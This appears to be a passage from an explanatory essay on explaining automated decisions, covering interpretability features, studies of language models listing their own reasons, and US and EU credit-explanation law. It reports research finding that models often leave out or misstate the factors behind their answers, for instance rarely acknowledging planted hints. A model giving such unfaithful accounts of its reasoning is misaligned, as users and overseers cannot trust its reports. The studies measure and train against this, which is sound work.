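### Concepts and internal features

A developer who needs the network can instead change what the list names. They could list concepts people already have, such as "striped" or "wheel", and measure how much each affects the output. One concept can stand for thousands of pixels, which makes the list shorter and readable. Concepts can also describe things that no patch can, such as the sepia tone behind the "retro" label that LIME couldn't explain.

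The drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts in advance, so the explanation will leave out anything else the network relies on. Selbst and Barocas note that deep networks can construct features with no equivalent in human thought. The nearest familiar word for such a feature may mislead readers.

Researchers can also look for features that the network itself has learned. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second model that represents the neurons' activity as a larger set of features, only some of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how to replace part of a language model with such features and graph how they affect one another and the output.

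*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports how many internal features and neurons a very small language model, Pythia-70M, uses to make a verb agree with its subject, one of the simplest tasks in English grammar. About 100 features account for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it takes about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Listing features is an improvement on listing neurons, but 100 is still 25 times as many reasons as a typical credit notice contains. The count covers the whole task, so a single sentence might need fewer features.

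The circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller and much less faithful, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance. The features also leave out part of the network's activity. Nobody has interpreted this remainder, but removing it severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the explanation depends on it.

Studies of single outputs usually start with far more than a dozen features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces each output through up to 7,500 of the most influential features, then keeps the smallest set that carries 80% of the influence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) allows up to 100,000 active features per graph, for prompts of only 8 to 20 tokens. The researchers set these limits partly to save memory, and the limits don't measure how many features an output needs. But such high limits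 would be unnecessary if a dozen features were usually enough.

The count also depends on how finely the second model divides the network's activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a neuron in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, that matched two features equally well. If the second model splits one influence into two features, each will look less important, just as several nearly identical debt inputs can push debt down a lender's list.

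### Language models that list their own reasons

Anyone can ask a language model for the three main reasons behind its decision. The model generates its answer one token at a time, like any other text, without changing any factor to check the result. The list may still be accurate, but only a separate test can establish that.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard for explanations, which should mention a factor if and only if it changed the decision. A model can fail by leaving out a factor that mattered or by naming one that didn't.

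In early tests, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry problem, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer models for both kinds of error. They gave each model a question along with a user's suggested answer, and asked it what its answer relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns.

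Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so its statements were almost uninformative. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case gave scores of 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

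Training can greatly improve this. Zhou and colleagues took four smaller open models, used the reruns to correct the models' statements, and trained them on the corrected versions, which raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. Teaching one of the models to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning worked much less well. That model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer, which is the part users see.

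Most decisions involve several factors from the start, rather than one planted hint. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each model also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from 400 such problems per topic, then used those weights to work out the main attribute behind its choices on 100 new problems.

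The attribute the model named matched the estimated one 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be errors in the estimate, which assumed that the attributes had separate effects and predicted only 80% of the models' choices. But the estimate was usually the better guide. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, hiding the estimated attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one.

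*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about five attributes, such as the ceiling height of an apartment. The training examples showed only the choices, not the preferences behind them. The weights the model later reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it was using, and this rose to 0.74 after the model was trained to report them. For the original GPT-4o, the correlation was only 0.10, so common-sense guesses about the preferences don't explain the result.

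This is good evidence that a model's account of its own decisions can contain real information. However, the model had learned to follow a weighted sum of five attributes, which is the kind of rule a list describes best. Plunkett and colleagues also asked about general preferences, and correct weights don't show which attribute decided a particular case unless the reader also knows the attributes' values in that case.

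Asking a model what would have changed its answer has similar problems. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the changes models suggested tended to be either larger than necessary or too small to change the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much more likely to suggest edits that changed their predictions. The factors a model lists may also disagree with the changes it suggests. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two records described the same thing. The features that ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 rated as most important were often not the ones they changed to get a different answer, while Claude 4.6 was more consistent.

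### Whether more influences mean more omissions

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a typical factor list. It asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to name their top three factors in two tasks. In one, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, using a profile with 18 factors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four kinds of risky content, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice.

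The researchers then changed each factor in turn, ran the model three times and recorded how often its decision changed. They also kept one factor and hid the others to see how often the decision stayed the same. The table shows how often at least one unnamed factor had a stronger effect than the weakest of the three named ones.

| Test | 3–4 factors present | 18 factors present |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor | 25.8% | 57.6% |
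| Keeping only that factor | 8.9% | 58.1% |

Omissions were much more common with 18 factors than with four, but Pawar and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger number of alternatives. If scores never tied, a random choice of three factors out of 18 would leave out a factor stronger than one it included 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for three out of four. The models did much better than chance in both tasks. Each score also came from only three runs, so an unnamed factor could score highly by luck, which is more likely to happen with 15 unnamed factors than with one. The comparison therefore shows that readers should expect a list of three to omit more when there are more factors, but not that models become worse at identifying their reasons.

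The lists left out important factors. Changing the strongest unnamed factor led to a different advisor about 70% of the time, nearly as often as changing the first factor on the list (73%) and more often than changing the second (58%) or third (48%). On average, the three named factors changed the decision 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the three strongest unnamed ones. Picking the strongest unnamed factors after seeing the scores slightly overstates their effect, but the model could clearly have given a different list that was about as good.

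More computation reduced some of these omissions. Without a reasoning stage, 76% of GPT-5.4's advisor lists left out a factor that scored higher when kept alone, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the named factors improved less steadily.

How close the factors are in influence may matter more than how many there are. Freedman and Toni sorted their cases by the gap between the two most influential attributes. The models named the wrong attribute as most influential 42% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, and 11% in the quarter with the largest. Two models that also made decisions with six attributes named the right one 64% and 56% of the time, within the range of their results with four. Adding factors may therefore do little harm if one still stands out, but one rarely does when a decision depends on many small influences.

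The three main models that Zhou and colleagues had trained also did worse with competing influences. They scored 0.86 to 0.88 when the prompt contained one suggestion, but 0.75 to 0.79 when it contained two pieces of information pointing to different answers. Most errors were omissions. The pairs included kinds of information that the single-suggestion test didn't, such as another AI's answer, so the number of influences may not account for the whole drop. Rerunning the model without each piece is still the more reliable check, but it takes more runs as the number of pieces grows, and removing one at a time can miss the influence of two pieces that support the same answer.

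Language models can also leave out reasons they have been given. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, used conventional software to find why a degree plan or project schedule couldn't be changed as a user wanted, and then had GPT-4o explain the reasons in prose. GPT-4o included every reason when there were fewer than five, but left out a substantial share when there were more, and in one example it mentioned only three of eight. Giving GPT-4o a map of how the reasons depended on one another raised the average share included from 64% to 84% for degree plans, and from 69% to 85% for project schedules. The test didn't require GPT-4o to identify the reasons for its own decisions, so these omissions would add to any that occur because a model can't identify its reasons.

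## Laws that require the main reasons for a decision

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976, long before lenders used neural networks, and it applies whatever kind of model made the decision. It also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

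Congress required lenders to explain refusals in order to discourage discrimination, help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes, and promote competition between lenders, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A short list of reasons can serve one of these aims without serving another.

### What a US credit notice must contain

Regulation B, the rule that puts ECOA into practice, requires a lender to give specific reasons and to include the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds more detail:

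- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile".
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Regulation B does not set a number of reasons. The familiar limit of four is advice from the commentary, which says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice concerns how many reasons are useful to applicants, not how many factors a model uses.

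These rules are easy to apply when a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy. The lender must name the bankruptcy, and that one reason is complete. There is less room for explanation when a scoring system neither passes nor fails an applicant and a loan officer then reviews the file and refuses her. The notice must include reasons from both stages, but the advice to give no more than four reasons applies to the combined total.

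The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second list when a lender used a credit score in the refusal. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. If information from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the bureau (PYMNTS, 2026, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*). The applicant then knows where to go to correct an error.

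The FCRA list doesn't replace the ECOA list, because the FCRA list explains the credit score and the ECOA list explains the lender's decision. For example, an applicant's credit score may be low because of high card balances, while the lender refused the loan mainly because the applicant hadn't been in their job long.

### How lenders choose the principal reasons

The commentary's two suggested methods both start from a system that gives points for each factor. Let sᵢ be the applicant's points for factor i and mᵢ the average points of a comparison group. The applicant's shortfall on that factor is

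gapᵢ = mᵢ − sᵢ

and the lender reports the factors with the largest gaps. The comparison group is either people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. In an additive points system, these gaps are the same as Shapley values measured against that group, with the sign reversed.

The gaps add up to the difference between the group's average total and the applicant's total. If the group is people who barely passed, that difference is roughly the number of points by which the applicant failed, so the gaps account for the refusal. If the group is all applicants, the difference may have little to do with the refusal. The invented applicant below scores 90, and the pass mark is 100.

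| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 2 | 30 | −10 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 32 | 12 | 18 | −2 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 27 | −3 | 37 | 7 |
| Total | 90 | 101 | 11 | 85 | −5 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, her main weakness is debt, and her length of employment is better than average. Compared with all applicants, her only weakness is length of employment. The second method would therefore cite her length of employment, which doesn't separate her from the people who got the loan, and leave out her debt, which does. Regulation B accepts either method.

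It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. This standard is hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't give separate points for each factor. The lender has to create them with a method such as SHAP, and if factors interact, the gaps depend on how that method divides their joint effects. No original set of points exists to check the results against.

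### A short list or an accurate one

The ban on leaving out a principal reason can conflict with the advice to list no more than four. In Winnie Taylor's example, a better value on any one of eight factors would have secured the loan. All eight could therefore count as principal reasons, in which case the lender would have to list them all.

The conflict is worse for applicant B, whose forty weaknesses each account for 2.5% of his shortfall. If a principal reason had to account for at least 10% of the shortfall, applicant A would have four principal reasons and B would have none. If a principal reason only had to be among the largest, all forty of B's weaknesses would qualify. The commentary doesn't define "principal", so a lender can send B any four of them.

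The most accurate short explanation for applicant B would be that his application was slightly weak almost everywhere, so his total score was too low. But Regulation B treats "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as insufficient, with good reason, since lenders could otherwise give everyone the same uninformative answer. The rule works well when a few factors stand out, but in B's case it rules out the explanation that would keep him from thinking that fixing four weaknesses is enough.

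A lender whose model uses hundreds of variables could group related factors so that a notice covers more of the decision, but broader labels give the applicant less specific information. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) addresses how lenders with complex models should use the agency's sample forms. According to the trade publication DSNews, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of particular spending habits would probably need to describe those habits, since "purchasing history" would be too general. Ticking the nearest reason on the form would not be enough either.

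The rules hardly cover joint effects. Lenders B and C, whose models combine income and debt in opposite ways, could both satisfy the commentary by listing "income" and "debt", because neither has to explain how the factors counted.

### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab and a Stanford team including Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess studied whether software can identify the principal reasons in a complex credit model. They tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on models that predicted credit card default. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks.

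Each tool listed the factors behind individual refusals. The researchers then changed those factors and measured how much the predicted risk changed, using randomly chosen factors for comparison. Some tools reliably found factors that mattered, even in the complex models. Others did less well, and no tool was best for every model and every task.

This is useful evidence that it is possible to get meaningful reasons from a complex credit model. But the test measures only whether the named factors matter, which is easier than covering most of the decision. If applicant B's lender used hundreds of factors, any four of his forty weaknesses would usually do better on the test than four factors chosen at random, but they would still leave out most of his shortfall.

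The choice of tool also matters more than the commentary implies. If some tools find the important factors and others don't, two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different notices, and only one might be accurate. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with banks, recommends checking how reliable an explanation technique is in the setting where the bank will use it.

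FinRegLab also gives a reason not to ban complex models. In its earlier simulations, machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% at the risk levels mainstream lenders are likely to use. At 2023 volumes, a 4% increase would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. Some people would get a loan from a complex model when a simple one would have refused them with clear reasons. Any comparison between a readable model and an accurate one should include these simulated gains.

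### Federal guidance in December 2026

The CFPB withdrew both of its circulars on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders couldn't use a model for credit decisions if it was too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own method was no defense. The agency wrote in a footnote that post hoc explanations approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

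Although the agency withdrew its explanation of the law, ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to describe the factors that the lender actually used. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, therefore argues that regulators should enforce the existing duty and reject complexity as an excuse. The text supports this reading because it makes no exception for complicated models. However, lenders and applicants no longer have a clear official statement that a post hoc list needs checking.

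The bank regulators haven't replaced it. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term that includes ordinary AI. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, the framework's position is that a bank's legal duties stay the same, although a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no enforceable standards.

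It is also aimed mainly at systems that generate text or act on their own. For other models, a footnote in OCC (2026) refers examiners to separate guidance on model risk. These would include most of the scorecards, tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks that lenders use. The OCC describes that guidance as unenforceable too, and won't criticize a bank for failing to follow it. A bank could still break Regulation B by sending an inaccurate notice, but neither document specifies how accurate a list must be or how much of a decision it should cover.

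Better Markets criticized the November framework on these grounds. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the group's complaint that banks can decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, and that models may reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because applicants already have a right to reasons but can't test whether those reasons are accurate.

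In a November 16 speech, which set no rule, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said that AI developers struggle to make their models explainable and replicable, and that regulators need to reduce the risk of AI reinforcing bias in consumer lending (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A refusal notice that lists "employment history" could therefore be accurate and still make a discriminatory pattern look like an ordinary judgment about income.

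### Colorado's duty to show the data

Colorado takes a different approach in its amended AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors.

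A lender giving a short list of main reasons would leave out a factor that ranked fifteenth. An applicant who can see all the data can still check that factor, and every other entry, without relying on anyone's ranking.

The Colorado disclosure doesn't show an applicant which entries mattered or how the model combined them, so it is good for finding errors but of little use in planning a new application. The federal list of principal reasons could help her decide what to check first.

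Together, the two laws give the applicant both a short list and a complete one, which avoids some of the conflict between brevity and completeness. This works best when she can understand each entry. A bank that feeds a document into a language model could show her the document, but not a clear list of factors.

### European rights to an explanation

European law has moved toward requiring companies to explain how they reach a decision, without requiring them to publish their models. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

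The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

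That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. It gives a customer something she can test, unlike a list of factors. It can also describe an interaction if the company reports what happens when two values change together. It is less useful to someone like applicant B, who needs twenty changes and could choose them in a vast number of ways, so the company would still have to decide which changes to describe.

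The court also ruled that a company cannot withhold an explanation simply because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Someone outside the company can therefore compare a partial explanation with the fuller account.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. People who suffer significant effects from a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organization using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. Like "principal reasons", the phrase "main elements" doesn't specify how many factors to list or whether two factors that act only in combination count as one element or two.

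Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, but it didn't propose postponing Article 86. If the right applies before the classification rules it depends on, it isn't clear what a refused applicant could demand in the meantime. The GDPR right doesn't depend on that timetable.

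### The dispute over partial reasons

All these laws accept that an explanation can leave things out. Whether they should depends on what people want to do with it.

Zerilli defends simplified reasons by comparing them with the ones people give. A judge who explains a sentence cites the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and doesn't describe the activity of her neurons or every influence on her thinking. We can still criticize her decision by asking whether the reasons she gave were good ones. Zerilli argues that if such explanations are enough for human decisions, explanations of machine decisions can also leave out much of the underlying computation.

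A list of the main factors can show that a decision rested on unacceptable grounds. If a faithful explanation shows that a lender relied heavily on an applicant's postcode, an observer can object without knowing the other 39 factors. But a list containing only acceptable factors doesn't show that the decision was acceptable, because the list may leave out an objectionable one.

The comparison with people also assumes that reasons commit the person who gives them. If a judge says that a defendant's youth justified a lighter sentence, lawyers can hold her to that in the next case and ask her to explain any difference. A list computed for one applicant doesn't commit the lender in this way, because the lender may treat the same debt differently in another application due to an interaction between factors that is not listed in either notice. Human reasons can be unreliable too, which is a reason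 to check both, and running a model again is much easier than repeating a trial.

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that post hoc explanations often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support moral judgments such as blame. A second algorithm produces the explanation after the first has made the decision, so people may think they understand the decision when they have only a plausible story about it. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where these work well. Where such a model would be less accurate, they want people to confront the trade-off openly.

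Their objection is strongest for people who want advice. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even exact SHAP scores can be a poor guide to what happens when a factor changes, and the average applicant can't run the model to find out. The objection is weaker for developers, who can treat a list as a hint about where to look and then test it. Some post hoc explanations are also more than stories. A counterfactual that a lender has checked by running the model is a fact about that model, and so is a provably sufficient set of factors, although both leave out other facts.

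Choosing an interpretable model doesn't reduce the number of factors needed to explain a decision. Applicant B's lender uses a simple points system, but four reasons still can't explain his refusal. An interpretable model does make it possible to identify the real reasons. It also lets an expert look up everything the notice omitted, but only if the lender discloses the model.

Barocas and colleagues are more concerned with who chooses the reasons. The lender picks one of many correct explanations when it chooses the baseline, how to group the factors, and how hard it assumes each one is to change. Even a lender acting in good faith has to guess which changes would be easiest for the applicant, or ask for more information about her life. A self-interested lender could list only true reasons and still hide an embarrassing factor or steer her toward something profitable for the lender.

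This objection applies to nearly everyone who has to rely on the lender's selection, including an applicant looking for an error or planning her next application, and an observer judging whether the decision was fair. It also suggests that ECOA is less effective at discouraging discrimination, since a lender that can choose between several accurate lists has less to fear from having to send one. The objection applies less to an auditor who can query the model, because she can look for the explanations the lender didn't choose.

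Lenders would have less discretion over which reasons to give if the selection method were fixed in advance. A regulator could require one comparison group, or make lenders record their method before they see the applications. An auditor could then repeat the calculation and check whether the lender had followed the method. A short list would still be incomplete, and the best method for finding errors may be a bad one for giving advice.
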